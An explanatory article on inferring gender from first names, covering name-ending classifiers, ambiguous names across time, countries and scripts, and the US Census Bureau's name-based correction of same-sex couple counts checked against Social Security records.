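A character-based model learns from labelled examples which letters and letter groups go with which gender. The simplest kind extends the NLTK classifier. The NLTK textbook points out that names ending in *-yn* are mostly women's, although names ending in *-n* tend to be men's, and that *-ch* is usually a man's ending, although *-h* is more often a woman's. Using the last two letters as well as the last one raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 78.2%. Brown's *Gender Inference from Character Sequences in Multinational First Names* added endings of three and four letters and trained the program on about 95,000 names from many countries. The program classified about 85% of another 40,600 names correctly. Because the two programs used different sets of names, the longer endings may not explain all of the improvement.

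In these models, longer endings can outweigh the rule that *-a* means a woman. For Joshua, Brown's program uses *-a*, *-ua*, *-hua* and *-shua*. The final *a* counts towards a woman, but *-shua* can outweigh it if nearly all the training names with that ending are men's. For Luca, the longest ending is the whole name, so if the program classifies it correctly, it may simply have learned that name. The program mentioned earlier that uses the last eight letters of a forename covers the whole of most names, so it can act as a lookup table for familiar names and as an ending rule for the rest.

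Longer endings can also make a program overconfident. Naive Bayes treats each ending as separate evidence, although every name that ends in *-ia* also ends in *-a*. Suppose both endings are 33.2 times as common among women's names as among men's, so *-ia* adds no information. The program still multiplies by 33.2 twice, and the probability that the name belongs to a woman rises from 98.3% to 99.9%. Someone who accepts only labels above 99% would now accept this one. More complex models can learn how letters work together, which reduces the double counting, but they still depend on the names they learned from.

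When a name is missing from every list, its ending is often the only evidence of gender. Guessing from the ending is most reasonable when the name is a new spelling or variant within a familiar naming tradition. For example, a program trained on English names could sensibly guess that someone called Katelynna is a woman.

A rule based on how a name ends still assigns a gender when the name comes from an unfamiliar tradition or doesn't belong to a person. *Is Nike Female?* (Moorthy, Pogacar and colleagues, 2018) trained a model on the endings of people's names and applied it to more than a thousand brand names, which it tended to classify as male. The social-media thread *Want to know a neat trick to tell the gender* tries the rule that a final *i* or *a* means a woman on Indian first names. The rule finds 78% of the women, missing names such as Komal and Poonam, but only 66% of the people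 it labels women are women, and it mislabels Ravi, Aditya and Krishna. Choosing the majority gender for each name finds 88% of the women, and 96% of the people it labels women are women. The thread is an informal source, but its examples are easy to check.

Writing a separate rule for each language does not always solve the problem. Larivière and colleagues listed women's and men's endings for Japanese first names that their other sources had not matched, and put *-ki*, *-o* and *-ya* on both lists.

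The names most likely to be missing from a lookup table often come from the traditions that the training data cover worst. In *Improving fair name-based prediction of gender in scientific communities*, Guariglia Migliore, D'Agostino and colleagues (2025) describe Gender Guesser, a commercial tool that infers gender from the form of a first name and, optionally, a surname. They report that it relies on NamSor, which was of little help with the names missing from Van Buskirk and colleagues' sources.

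## What makes a name ambiguous

A written name is ambiguous in a population if more than one gender makes up a substantial share of the people who have it. The same name can therefore be clear in one country, decade or script and ambiguous in another. Extra information about a person helps resolve the ambiguity only if it addresses the cause.

| Why the name is ambiguous | Example | Information that helps most |
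|---|---|---|
| Parents in one place and time give it to girls and boys | Leslie, for Americans born in 1950 | Evidence other than the name |
| Custom differs between countries | Andrea in Italy and Germany | The country whose custom the parents followed |
| Custom changes over time | Leslie in 1900 and 2000 | Birth year |
| Latin letters merge different names | 张伟 and 张薇, both written Zhang Wei | The original script |
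| Someone has shortened it | J. or Alex | The full name |

### Ambiguous names and rare names

Software often returns "unknown" both for an ambiguous name and for a rare one, but more data would help only with the rare one. Suppose a table has three records for a name, all of them for women. This is weak evidence, because even if half the people with that name were men, three records would all have the same gender a quarter of the time. More records could show whether the name is ambiguous. If the table already has 3,000 records, split evenly between men and women, more records would only confirm that it is.

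Thelwall and Mas-Bleda (2020), in *A gender equality paradox in academic publishing*, set one cut-off for names shared by men and women and another for names with little data. For journal articles from 31 countries, they looked up each first author in Gender API, an online service. They accepted a gender only if at least 90% of the people with that name in that country shared it and the service had at least ten web profiles as evidence. With exactly ten profiles, an evenly shared name would pass both tests by chance about 2% of the time.

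*The Legibility Gap* (2026) puts androgynous names and names unknown to its software in one category. The software assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. Because the category combines the two kinds of name, these figures can't show how much of the gap better data would close.

*How accurate are gender detection tools* (Sebo, 2022) partly separates the two. Sebo tested three tools on 20,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters, then removed every name that the source listed for both women and men. Among the names that Gender API labelled, the share with the wrong label fell from 42% to 25%. But the share of all names it could not label rose from 40% to 54%, because the remaining names were more often missing from its records.

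Sebo also went back to the full list and gave the tool only the second syllable of the two-syllable names it had failed to label. The tool could now label nearly all of them because the syllables were common enough to be in the records, but they were so ambiguous that about 38% of the new labels were wrong.

Adding detail can also turn an ambiguous name into a rare one, because it divides the records into smaller groups. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted*, ran 10,000 Chinese names in Pinyin through Genderize. Specifying that the people were Chinese made its labels 3.3 percentage points more accurate, but cut the share of names it could label from 79% to 50%. Some of the names it missed even without a country were rare rather than ambiguous. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about a quarter of those, and 88% of its labels matched the name's majority gender.

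### Names shared within one population

In the United States, 52% of the babies named Leslie in 1950 were girls and 48% were boys, according to *Jane, John … Leslie?* (Blevins and Mullen, 2015). Even someone who knows that a Leslie was born there in that year can guess the person's gender little better than by tossing a coin, and more birth records wouldn't improve the guess.

Some names look ambiguous only because a list doesn't show how often each gender has them. The NLTK lists of women's and men's names, for example, both include Abby and Bill, although nearly all Abbys are women and nearly all Bills are men. Blevins and Mullen estimate that 4.7% of the names in the collection look ambiguous for this reason, even though the counts in birth records would support a reasonable prediction.

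### Names that change over time

About 92% of the American babies named Leslie in 1900 were boys. The name was balanced in 1950, but only temporarily, and by 2000 about 96% of the babies given it were girls. A table that pools all these births makes Leslie look ambiguous, even though it was clearly a man's name in 1900 and a woman's name in 2000. Misa (2022), in *Temporal Analysis and Gender Bias in Computing*, compared American records from five years between 1900 and 2000 and identified 300 names whose gender had measurably shifted.

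Blevins and Mullen built *gender*, a free package for the programming language R that takes birth year into account. Its table has a separate row for each name in each year. The program finds the name's row for the person's birth year, or adds up the rows for a range of years if the exact year is unknown, and then calculates the shares of girls and boys with that name.

For a Sidney born in 1935, the table has 93 girls and 974 boys, so the probability that the person is a man is 91.3%. If we know only that Sidney was born in the 1930s, the totals are 697 girls and 9,413 boys, which gives 93.1%. For a Sidney born in 2012, the program gives a 60.7% probability that the person is a woman.

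The early American records need a correction first. The Social Security system began in the 1930s, so people born in 1900 appear in its data only if they lived long enough to apply. Nearly 70% of them are women, which Blevins and Mullen suspect is because women tend to live longer. They recommend census records for births before 1930, and their program also reweights the Social Security data as if half of each year's babies were girls. A name with 100 women and 100 men in the records for 1900 would count as about 30% female after reweighting, because the data includes so few men born that year.

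Historians often don't know when a person was born. To classify about 80,000 history dissertations by their authors' gender, Blevins and Mullen assumed that each author finished between the ages of 25 and 45. Someone who finished a dissertation in 1980 would then have been born between 1935 and 1955. That range helps little with the name Leslie, which was shifting from mostly male to mostly female in those years, but it helps a lot with names that shifted earlier, later or more suddenly.

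Madison was an uncommon boys' name until about 1985, but by the early 2000s it was one of the ten most popular names for American girls. A table without dates would label every Madison a woman, which is right for nearly everyone with the name but wrong for the older men. There are too few of these men to affect the overall score much. Blevins and Mullen find that names that move from boys to girls generally become more popular as they do, and that names rarely move the other way.

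### Why shared names seldom stay balanced

Names given equally to girls and boys are rare. The sociologists Lieberson, Dumais and Baumann (2000) examined almost 11 million Illinois births from 1916 to 1989, plus data for 1995, in a study described in Harvard Magazine's *The Half-life of Robin and Kim*. They counted a name as androgynous if girls and boys each made up at least a third of the children who received it. Only 1% to 2% of children had such a name, and the share barely rose over the period. For the average child, fewer than 3% of the children with the same name were of the other sex, so a table built from those births, year by year, would have misclassified fewer than 3% of the children. But the study covered only white births, because newly invented names became much more common among Black children from the 1960s.

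Lieberson and colleagues used the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation to explain why so few names stay balanced between boys and girls. In that model, once enough Black families have moved into a mixed neighbourhood, white families leave until the area is segregated. Similarly, once enough girls have a name, parents stop choosing it for boys. The researchers argue that parents of boys are quicker to abandon a shared name because boys have higher social status, and so more to lose from being mistaken for girls. In 1995, 8% of the daughters of college-educated parents in Illinois had one of 45 common androgynous names, compared with 3% of the sons.

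Kim is their most striking example. In the Illinois data, 153 boys and 90 girls were named Kim in 1953. The actress Kim Novak became a major film star the next year, and by 1957 the name went to 76 boys and 453 girls. The timing makes Novak's influence plausible, but one case isn't enough to show that names given to both sexes usually shift toward one.

*The stability of androgynous names* (2021) argues that androgynous names usually stay androgynous. Using American data from 1880 to 2016, it finds that most of them become more or less popular with girls and boys at the same time, and that they stay in use longer than other names. It agrees that such names are rare, but calls them "stably androgynous". It also offers another explanation for why Leslie and Ashley shifted towards girls. Parents came to like girls' names that end in a long *e* sound, which moved many names towards girls and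 could explain the shift even if parents of boys weren't avoiding these two.

The disagreement matters for classification because a person's birth year will indicate the gender of most people with shared names if those names tend to tip toward one gender, but not if they tend to stay shared. The newer study covers more years, but both explanations can be true of different names. Kim, for example, shifted abruptly after 1953. The share of androgynous names also need not stay low. Semafor's *Americans are increasingly giving babies androgynous names* reports that American parents now give Charlie, Blake, Dakota and Rory to girls and boys in almost equal numbers.

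The gender a name suggests depends on how other parents use it. In Illinois in 1953, more boys than girls were named Kim. Four years later, strangers had more reason to expect a Kim to be a girl, even if he was a boy named in 1953. Governments also influence parents' choices. Iceland kept separate lists of approved names for girls and boys until a 2019 law opened every approved name to everyone. An older Icelandic register will therefore make names look more strictly divided by gender than the law now requires.

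### Names that differ between countries

Andrea is a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany and the United States. It looks ambiguous in a table that combines the three countries, but it is clear in each country's own records. Knowing the correct country is therefore enough to classify Andrea, which is not true of Leslie in 1950.

A name's gender can also appear to change over time because its use differs between countries. In the American records, 82% of the babies named Jan in 1965 were girls, but 86% of those in 1998 were boys. Blevins and Mullen suspect that Jan is two names with one spelling, an English name for women and a Scandinavian name for men. Van Buskirk and colleagues likewise note that Jan can look female in American data and male worldwide. If Jan is two names, knowing the birth year of a Norwegian Jan would not help someone classify that person with an American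 table.

Thelwall and Mas-Bleda looked up every name separately for each country, so their results show how much ambiguity remains once the country is known. The shares below, calculated from their counts, are of articles whose first author had a name that passed both of their cut-offs. They exclude names for which the service had no records.

| Country of the first author's institution | Articles with a clearly gendered name |
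|---|---|
| Italy | 97% |
| Germany | 89% |
| United States | 76% |
| South Korea | 45% |
| China | 15% |
| Taiwan | 12% |

In Italy, knowing the country removes nearly all the ambiguity. The American figure is lower, probably partly because of immigration, since the country here is where an author works, not necessarily where they are from. A country can also contain several naming traditions. Thelwall and Mas-Bleda stopped their list just before Malaysia because they would have needed separate rules for Malay, Chinese and Indian names.

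### Names that lose information in Latin letters

The very low figures for China and Taiwan have a different cause. The character 伟, meaning "great", is typical of men's names, while 薇, the name of a plant, is typical of women's. A Chinese reader can therefore guess that 张伟 is a man and 张薇 a woman. In Pinyin both are Zhang Wei, and no amount of data about people called Wei can show which character a particular person uses.

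The characters in these two names have different tones, so tone marks would distinguish them, but Western records usually omit the marks. Even with tone marks, many characters would be spelled the same way. Complexity Science Hub's *This is Not My Gender* counts 37 commonly used characters pronounced *yì*, including the masculine 毅 and the feminine 薏. Without tone marks, thousands of characters share 375 syllables.

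To estimate the loss, Complexity Science Hub's *About Not My Gender* scored each character by how strongly it leans towards women's or men's names. It then gave each syllable the average score of its characters, weighted by how common those characters are in names. It found that the syllable scores explain 24% of the variation among the characters. Most given names have two syllables and both can supply evidence, so software may be able to classify more than 24% of people.

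A more direct comparison uses the same 9,800 people, half women and half men, from a 2005 Chinese census sample. Pan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *For the Underrepresented in Gender Bias Research*, trained a program on 58 million records of names in characters, and it classified 81.5% of the 9,800 correctly. Du and Zhang (2024), in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*, trained another program on the same records but tested it with Pinyin alone, and it classified 71.7% correctly. The programs differ in design, so the script may not account for all of the difference.

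Even when names were written in characters, the program was wrong for almost a fifth of the people. Some Chinese names are ambiguous in any script, and some people have names usually given to the other gender. Lin Dan, a male Olympic badminton champion, has a given name, 丹, that is more common among women. Combining characters can also change which gender a name is associated with. Pan and colleagues point out that 胜 ("win") and 男 ("male") each appear more often in men's names, but 胜男 ("triumph over males") is a woman's name.

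More data did little to close the gap. Du and Zhang's program improved more and more slowly as they added records. In a separate test, they trained it only on other people from the census sample, fewer than 8,000 at a time, and it was right for 73.4%, slightly more than after training on all 58 million records from elsewhere. Converting each Pinyin name into its most likely characters and classifying those did not work either. Du and Zhang got 68.3% right this way, because the conversion discards every other possibility.

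Pipal and colleagues calculated the best score any tool could reach from Pinyin given names alone. They used the recorded genders of about 30 million company shareholders in China and deliberately picked many ambiguous names. A tool that assigned every name on their list its majority gender would be right for 79.7% of people, counting each name equally. For the most ambiguous names, the limit is 55.5%, and the tools they tested scored between 50.9% and 52.0%, barely better than chance.

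Romanisation can make names rare as well as ambiguous. The physicist Chen-Ning Yang used an older spelling of a name that Pinyin writes as Zhenning, so a table of Pinyin names might not include his spelling. Romanisation also removes information from names in other scripts. Indian scripts distinguish the man's name Krishna from the woman's name by the final vowel, which English spelling usually writes as *a* in both.

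The original script would help with all of these names, but English-language journals seldom print it. Chik reports in *What's in a Chinese name* that Chinese scientists want it for a different reason: readers struggle to tell them apart from colleagues by their Pinyin names alone.

### Initials, nicknames and chosen names

Shortening can make different names look the same, much as romanisation does. "J." could stand for John or Jane, and Alex for Alexander or Alexandra. A birth year or country helps only a little with an initial, because every generation and most countries have women's and men's names that begin with J. The full name usually removes the ambiguity, and sometimes appears on another paper by the same author. Some Korean names may be ambiguous for a similar reason. Thelwall and Mas-Bleda list Kyung, Jin and Young among the mostly male names that many South Korean women also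 have, but Korean given names usually have two syllables, so some of these may be only half of a longer name.

Some people want their names to be ambiguous. Pilcher, a sociologist, treats naming as one way people "do" gender and can redo it. Lockhart and colleagues note that people may choose an androgynous name, or publish under initials, to resist being assigned a gender.

These choices also make the usual probabilities unreliable. Suppose 60 men and 40 women in a field have first names beginning with J, and half of these women but only a tenth of the men use initials. The people listed as "J." are then 20 women and 6 men, so "J. Smith" has a 77% chance of being a woman, rather than the 40% calculated from everyone whose first name begins with J.

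A table of baby names has the same weakness when people choose their own names. It records the babies whose parents named them Alex, but the adults who later choose that name may include many more non-binary people. In 2023 the Czech interior ministry published a list of about 4,000 gender-neutral names, intended particularly for transgender people. Czech birth records would contain little information about who picks a name from that list. Asking the person would settle their gender, and an old record under a previous name might too, but using that record would override the person's choice.

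## Family words and titles as evidence of gender

The words around a name can indicate a person's gender when the name doesn't. In "Alex is Kim's wife", neither name is a reliable guide, but "wife" means a married woman, so Alex is a woman. This inference relies on the meaning of "wife" and not on naming customs, so it works however rare or ambiguous the name is. It fails mainly when the writer is joking or the software attaches "wife" to the wrong person.

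The same sentence is weaker evidence about Kim, since women can have wives too.

| Word in "Alex is Kim's …" | What follows about Alex | What follows about Kim |
|---|---|---|
| wife | A woman | A man, but only if all couples are of opposite sex |
| husband | A man | A woman, but only if all couples are of opposite sex |
| aunt, daughter | A woman | Nothing |
| spouse, cousin | Nothing | Nothing |

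An Icelandic patronymic such as Jónsdóttir contains the word for "daughter", so it identifies a woman just as "daughter" does. "Spouse" is gender-neutral, but software that assumes couples are of opposite sexes can still infer a gender from it. If its data lists Kim as a man, it will label his spouse a woman.

### What "my wife" reveals about the speaker

Many people post on social media under invented names, so researchers have looked for clues to gender in the posts themselves. In *Classifying Latent User Attributes in Twitter*, Rao and colleagues (2010) trained a program to predict users' gender from their tweets, using clues that included phrases such as "my wife". The best version was right for about 72% of users, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That score is for all the clues together, so it doesn't show how reliable "my wife" is on its own.

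*Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census* (O'Connell and Feliz, 2011) reports 56.5 million opposite-sex married couples in the US and, after a correction explained below, about 132,000 same-sex couples who described themselves as spouses. If half of those same-sex couples were women, about 132,000 women and 56.5 million men had wives. By this rough estimate, a rule that everyone with a wife is a man would have misclassified all of these women while being right for 99.8% of people with wives.

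A stricter threshold wouldn't help these women, because a program that counts "my wife" as evidence of a man increases its confidence in the wrong label each time one of them uses the phrase. The rule would also be much less accurate in some groups, such as the followers of a lesbian magazine, than in the country as a whole.

Language models show a related bias when they infer a relationship rather than a gender. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction from Large Language Models*, gave models conversations between two characters and changed only the characters' names. The models were less likely to predict a romantic relationship when both names suggested the same gender than when they suggested a woman and a man. They were also less likely to predict one when the pair included an Asian name. The researchers found that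 the models' internal representations of Asian names held less information about gender.

### How the census treated two spouses of the same sex

The US Census Bureau built the opposite-sex assumption into national statistics, and its staff later documented the consequences in detail. On the census form, a household reports each person's sex and relationship to the householder, someone who owns or rents the home. The Bureau used to combine the two answers to decide whether a couple was of the same sex. It also edits the answers before publishing any figures, filling in blanks and changing answers that seem to contradict each other. In 1990 and 2000, it treated two spouses of the same sex as a contradiction.

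Suppose a census form lists John as the householder and Robert, also male, as his husband. According to O'Connell and Gooding's *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data*, the 1990 edit would have kept Robert as a spouse and usually changed his sex, so the statistics would have shown John with a wife. The 2000 edit would have left both men's sex unchanged and recorded Robert as an unmarried partner.

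In *Counting Same-sex Couples*, O'Connell and Lofquist (2009) give three reasons for the switch. Checks had found that people answered the sex question more reliably than any other on the form, so it made little sense to change that answer. The Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 also required federal agencies to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman. In a 1998 trial census, same-sex couples who called themselves spouses were older than those who chose "unmarried partner" and more likely to be living with their children. This suggested that many of them had chosen "spouse" deliberately, and "unmarried partner" was the closest category the Bureau would accept.

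Neither edit was right for everyone. If Robert is a man, the 1990 edit wrongly changed his sex to female, and the 2000 edit wrongly recorded him as an unmarried partner. But if John's spouse is Mary, and somebody ticked "male" for her by mistake, the 1990 edit would have corrected the mistake, while the 2000 edit would have recorded her as John's unmarried male partner. Because both edits used only the answers about sex and relationship, they could not distinguish Robert from Mary.

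The Bureau published a count of 594,391 same-sex couples for 2000. O'Connell and Lofquist reported that about 253,000 of them, or 43%, had originally described themselves as spouses, at a time when no state allowed them to marry. Some of these couples had entered civil unions, and others thought of themselves as married. Outside researchers couldn't identify them because the public data files didn't mark the answers the Bureau had changed. The Bureau went on changing same-sex spouses into unmarried partners until 2013, nine years after Massachusetts began to marry same-sex couples.

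### One wrong box in a thousand

People rarely tick the wrong box for sex, but there are so many opposite-sex couples that even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count of same-sex ones. The United States had about 55 million opposite-sex married couples in the late 2000s. O'Connell and Feliz calculate that if one couple in 1,000 had the wrong box ticked for one partner, 55,000 of them would appear in the data as same-sex spouses. At most about 50,000 same-sex couples had legally married in the country by 2010, so the misclassified couples could outnumber the actual same-sex marriages.

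Mistakes by same-sex couples don't cancel out those by opposite-sex couples. If one in 1,000 of 50,000 same-sex married couples ticked a wrong box, only 50 would disappear from the count. The problem is smaller for unmarried couples. There were only 5.6 million opposite-sex ones, so the same error rate would create 5,600 false same-sex couples, compared with hundreds of thousands of real ones.

The problem arises whenever statisticians count a small group that can be confused with a large one. Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records*, give the example of young widows and widowers. About 49,000 Americans under 30 were widowed in 2012. If 0.1% of older widowed people had mistakenly given an age under 30, the count would have risen by almost 15,000.

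The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, showed signs of a problem before the 2010 census. In 2007 an estimated 341,000 same-sex couples described themselves as spouses, although Massachusetts, the only state where they could marry, had issued them about 11,000 marriage licences.

O'Connell and Lofquist estimated, without using names, how many of these couples were the result of someone marking the wrong box. Interviewers who recorded a spouse of the same sex saw a screen asking them to confirm it, so their records should have contained few mistakes. Those records had 0.54 same-sex spouses for each same-sex unmarried partner. At that ratio, the 295,000 unmarried partners on the postal forms would correspond to about 160,000 spouses, but the forms had 277,000. The excess of about 118,000 was 16% of all the same-sex couples in the survey. The estimate assumes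 that people answer an interviewer as they would a paper form, but some couples may not want to tell a stranger that they are gay.

In 2008 the Bureau improved the layout of the survey's postal form and the way it processed the answers. The estimated number of same-sex spouses fell to about 150,000 that year, even though California and Connecticut legalised same-sex marriage.

The 2010 census then reported 901,997 same-sex couples, 52% more than the survey found that year. The main suspected cause was the paper form that census-takers filled in at homes that had not returned their own. It used a grid similar to the survey's old layout, and Pew Research Center's *Census Bureau* reports that census-takers had to enter information about the same person on two pages. The form had no prompt to confirm a same-sex spouse. Another odd result was that a band of states from Georgia to New Mexico had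 above-average shares of same-sex spouses, although all of them had laws against same-sex marriage.

O'Connell and Feliz considered whether the mistake could lie in the relationship box instead. "Biological son or daughter" came directly below "Husband/wife" on the form, so a parent could have ticked "Husband/wife" for a child. That would have produced many "couples" 20 to 30 years apart in age, but in Texas, they found an average gap of only a year or two.

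### The first-name index

To find errors in recorded sex, the Bureau compared it with people's names. An early look at the records turned up people such as a "Harold" recorded as female, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimating the Size of a Small Population*. O'Connell and Feliz then used an index of how many of every 1,000 people with a given first name in each state were male. An index of 950 means that 95% of the people with that name in that state were male.

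Unusually for a lookup table, the index takes its reference population from the census itself, so it closely matches the people it classifies. Each state has a separate index, which takes some account of local custom. Pew Research Center gives O'Connell's example that someone named Jean is likely to be a woman in Wyoming but may well be a man in Louisiana, where many families have French roots. The records used to build the index contain the same kind of wrongly marked boxes that it is supposed to detect, but too few to move many names across a 95% threshold.

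The rule worked as follows:

1. Take a couple whose form records both partners as male, and look up both first names in the index for their state.
2. If either name belongs to women at least 95% of the time, assume that the form has the wrong sex for that person, and remove the couple from the same-sex count.
3. For a couple recorded as two women, do the same with names that belong to men at least 95% of the time.
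4. Keep every other couple, including those with ambiguous names, blank names or names too rare to have an index.

The census recorded 31,763 couples of two men in Texas. By this rule, the householder had a woman's name in 2,193 of them, and the partner did in 7,193. Both counts include 35 couples in which both people did, so the rule removed 9,351 couples in total, or 29%. Lowering the cut-off from 95% to 90% would have removed only 437 more, so the result hardly depended on the exact threshold.

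The couples in question may well be same-sex couples. For example, two people called Mary and Susan, both recorded as men, may be two women who live together. O'Connell and Feliz removed these couples anyway because they considered such records too unreliable to use. The 35 couples made up about one in 1,000 same-sex couples across the states.

The position of the suspicious names is good evidence that most of them came from people marking the wrong sex on the census form. Married couples usually list the husband as the householder, as 87% did in 2000. In those couples, marking the wife as male records two men, with a woman's name in the partner's place, and marking the husband as female records two women, with a man's name in the householder's place.

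O'Connell and Lofquist had found this pattern in a trial census in Queens, New York, in 2004. They looked at couples who called themselves spouses and were recorded as the same sex, and counted the people whose names belong to the other sex at least 99% of the time. Among couples recorded as two men, 10% of householders and 29% of partners had such names. Among couples recorded as two women, 28% of householders and 8% of partners did. If these were real same-sex couples with unusual names, there would be no reason for such names to be more common among partners in male couples but among householders in female couples.

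### What the rule did to the count

O'Connell and Feliz published the corrected figures as "preferred estimates".

| Same-sex couples in the 2010 census | Original count | After the name rule | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried partners | 552,620 | 514,735 | 7% |
| Spouses | 349,377 | 131,729 | 62% |
| All | 901,997 | 646,464 | 28% |

The rule removed 62% of the married couples in the original count, which was therefore 165% higher than the new one. Pew Research Center incorrectly describes the original count as 62% higher.

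The gap between 7% and 62% comes from the relative sizes of the groups, not from married people being more careless. On postal forms, the rule found about 0.2 false same-sex couples for every 100 opposite-sex married couples and 0.3 for every 100 opposite-sex unmarried ones. On the census-takers' forms, it found about 1.1 for both. But there were about 430 opposite-sex married couples for each same-sex couple in the corrected count of spouses, and only 13 opposite-sex unmarried couples for each same-sex unmarried one.

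The correction also changed where same-sex spouses seemed to live, with every state from Georgia to New Mexico dropping below the national average. To compare 2010 with 2000, O'Connell and Feliz applied each state's 2010 error rates to the opposite-sex couples in the earlier census, and concluded that 83% of the same-sex spouses it recorded were probably opposite-sex couples. The number of same-sex spouses grew by 38% over the decade in the original counts, but nearly tripled in the corrected ones. The corrected figure for 2000 is much rougher, however. In six states, including Iowa and Wisconsin, the method predicted more false same-sex couples than the census had counted in total.

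The Bureau applied the name rule only to couples recorded as being of the same sex, so it could not catch same-sex couples who ticked a wrong box and were counted as opposite-sex. But O'Connell and Gooding had already modelled what would happen if the Bureau checked every couple's names. In the Queens trial, between 1% and 2% of opposite-sex couples had a name that seemed to contradict a recorded sex. Applied to the 59 million opposite-sex couples in the 2000 census, those rates would have created about 0.6 to 1.2 million new "same-sex" couples, or roughly one to two for every same-sex couple in the original count.

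Nearly all of those new couples would have been false. When a name contradicts a recorded sex, either somebody ticked the wrong box or the person has an unusual name for their sex. Among couples recorded as same-sex spouses, a wrong box was usually the better explanation because such errors were so common. Among couples recorded as opposite-sex, an unusual name is far more likely than a same-sex couple with a wrong box, because same-sex couples are so rare. The one-sided rule is therefore sensible for estimating a total, but it meant that the Bureau questioned the recorded sex of a man called Alicia only if he had a husband.

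### The check against Social Security records

The first evidence that the correction had worked was that its results agreed with the American Community Survey, which put the number of same-sex couples in 2010 at 593,324. *Estimating the Size of a Small Population* cites this agreement as a reason for confidence in the preferred estimates. But the survey turned out to be a poor check on the figures for married couples. Kreider and Lofquist compared its records with the Social Security Administration's record of each person's sex, and found that 57% of the couples listed in the survey as same-sex spouses were a man and a woman.

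They did the same for 57.5 million couples in the 2010 census. According to the Social Security records, 73% of the couples recorded as same-sex spouses were opposite-sex couples, compared with 7% of those recorded as same-sex unmarried partners. The name rule had removed 62% of the spouses and 7% of the unmarried partners.

They also tested the names directly. The table shows how often a decisive name, one shared by people who are at least 95% the same sex, matched the sex on the person's Social Security record.

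| How the census recorded the couple | Women's names that agreed | Men's names that agreed | People without a decisive name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex spouses | 98.2% | 97.4% | 15% |
| Same-sex unmarried partners | 99.4% | 99.2% | 12% |
| Opposite-sex spouses | 99.5% | 99.4% | 13% |
| Opposite-sex unmarried partners | 99.4% | 99.3% | 13% |

The last column probably explains why the name rule found fewer false spouses than the Social Security records did. A false couple normally has one wrong box, and the rule can detect the error only if the name of the person with the wrong box is decisive, which is true about 87% of the time. Multiplying 73% by 0.87 gives about 63%, almost exactly the share that the rule removed.

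Social Security records are imperfect too. The Bureau linked them to census forms by details such as name, address and age, so it will have matched some people to the wrong record. Some people also change the sex on their record after a gender transition. But only about 1% of couples included someone whose record showed a past change, and the rate was similar for same-sex and opposite-sex couples, so transitions can't explain a mismatch of 73%.

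Couples whose reported same-sex marriage conflicted with Social Security records also resembled opposite-sex married couples in age and education. In the American Community Survey, householders in these couples were 57 years old on average, and 29% had at least a bachelor's degree. The figures were 52 and 36% for opposite-sex marriages, but 46 and 58% for same-sex marriages that the records confirmed. The uncorrected data therefore made same-sex married couples look older and less educated than they were.

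### How many real couples the rule removed

The name rule must also have removed some genuine same-sex couples. An Italian man called Andrea who lives with his husband in Ohio would probably be one example, since Andrea is a woman's name to most Americans. The Bureau's tables allow a rough estimate of the number, although the arithmetic below is not the Bureau's own:

1. Assume that the Social Security results hold for all couples in the census. Then 93% of the 552,620 unmarried couples were genuine, or about 514,000. So were 27.5% of the 349,377 spousal couples, or about 96,000.
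2. The rule removes a genuine couple if either partner has a decisive name for the other sex. According to the Social Security records, about 0.6% of people in the unmarried group had such a name, and 1.9% of those in the spousal group.
3. Each couple has two people, so the rule would remove about 1.2% of the genuine unmarried couples and 3.7% of the genuine spousal ones.
4. That comes to about 6,200 unmarried couples and 3,600 spousal couples, or roughly 10,000 altogether.

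On this estimate, the rule removed about 25 false couples for each genuine one, and lost fewer than 2% of the genuine couples. The true number of genuine couples removed could be lower, because some of the apparent contradictions in step 2 will have come from linking people to the wrong Social Security records. It could also be higher, because among same-sex marriages in the American Community Survey that the records confirmed, 3.3% of householders and 4.6% of spouses had a name that pointed to the other sex. Those rates would raise the spousal figure from 3,600 to about 7,600. But the rates are best read as an upper limit, since they include people with ambiguous names, to whom the 95% rule would not have applied.

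The rule's bigger failing was that it left many man-woman couples in the same-sex count. By the same arithmetic, they made up about 39,000 of the 131,729 spousal couples it kept, or three in ten. At the time, the Bureau considered even the revised count too high, Pew Research Center reports, because perhaps only 80,000 same-sex couples in the country were legally married.

These errors are tolerable in a national total, and the corrected count is clearly better than the original. But the correction is less satisfactory for individual couples. About 10,000 of them had probably filled in the form correctly, but the Bureau left them out of its preferred estimates because of their names, and they had no way of knowing that it had.

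### How the question is asked now

The Census Bureau has since changed the question so it no longer has to infer the type of couple from two separate boxes. The Washington Times (2018) quotes a spokesperson on the options for the 2020 census: "opposite-sex husband/wife/spouse", "same-sex husband/wife/spouse", "opposite-sex unmarried partner" and "same-sex unmarried partner". The American Community Survey has used the same four categories since 2019. The Bureau also replaced "No husband or wife present" with "No spouse present" in its tables.

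A couple's answers now indicate twice whether they are a same-sex or opposite-sex couple, so software can spot a mistake while the person is still filling in the form. Suppose someone answering online says that Mary is John's opposite-sex spouse but records both as female. *Improving Measurement of Same-Sex Couple Households in Census Bureau Surveys* (Kreider, Bates and Mayol-García, 2017) describes tests in which the website first asks whether the relationship is correct, then whether each person's sex is correct. The person can change the answers or leave them as they are.

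In a 2015 trial with about 1.2 million households, 0.5% of opposite-sex married couples who replied by post gave inconsistent answers, compared with 0.03% of those who replied online. At those rates, 56 million couples would include 280,000 with inconsistent answers if all replied by post, and about 17,000 if all replied online. The automatic online check explains only part of the difference, because people who reply online also tend to be younger and more educated. The website also asks how Mary is related to John, whereas the paper form asks how she is related to "Person 1", which is easier to get wrong.

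Walker, Kreider and Taylor (2022), in *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*, used first names that strongly indicate sex to measure the improvement in the American Community Survey. The share of same-sex married couples in which at least one partner's name contradicted the recorded sex fell from 44.0% in 2013 to 19.2% in 2018 and 3.2% in 2019, the first year of the revised relationship question. Much of the fall came before the question changed, probably because more people were answering online.

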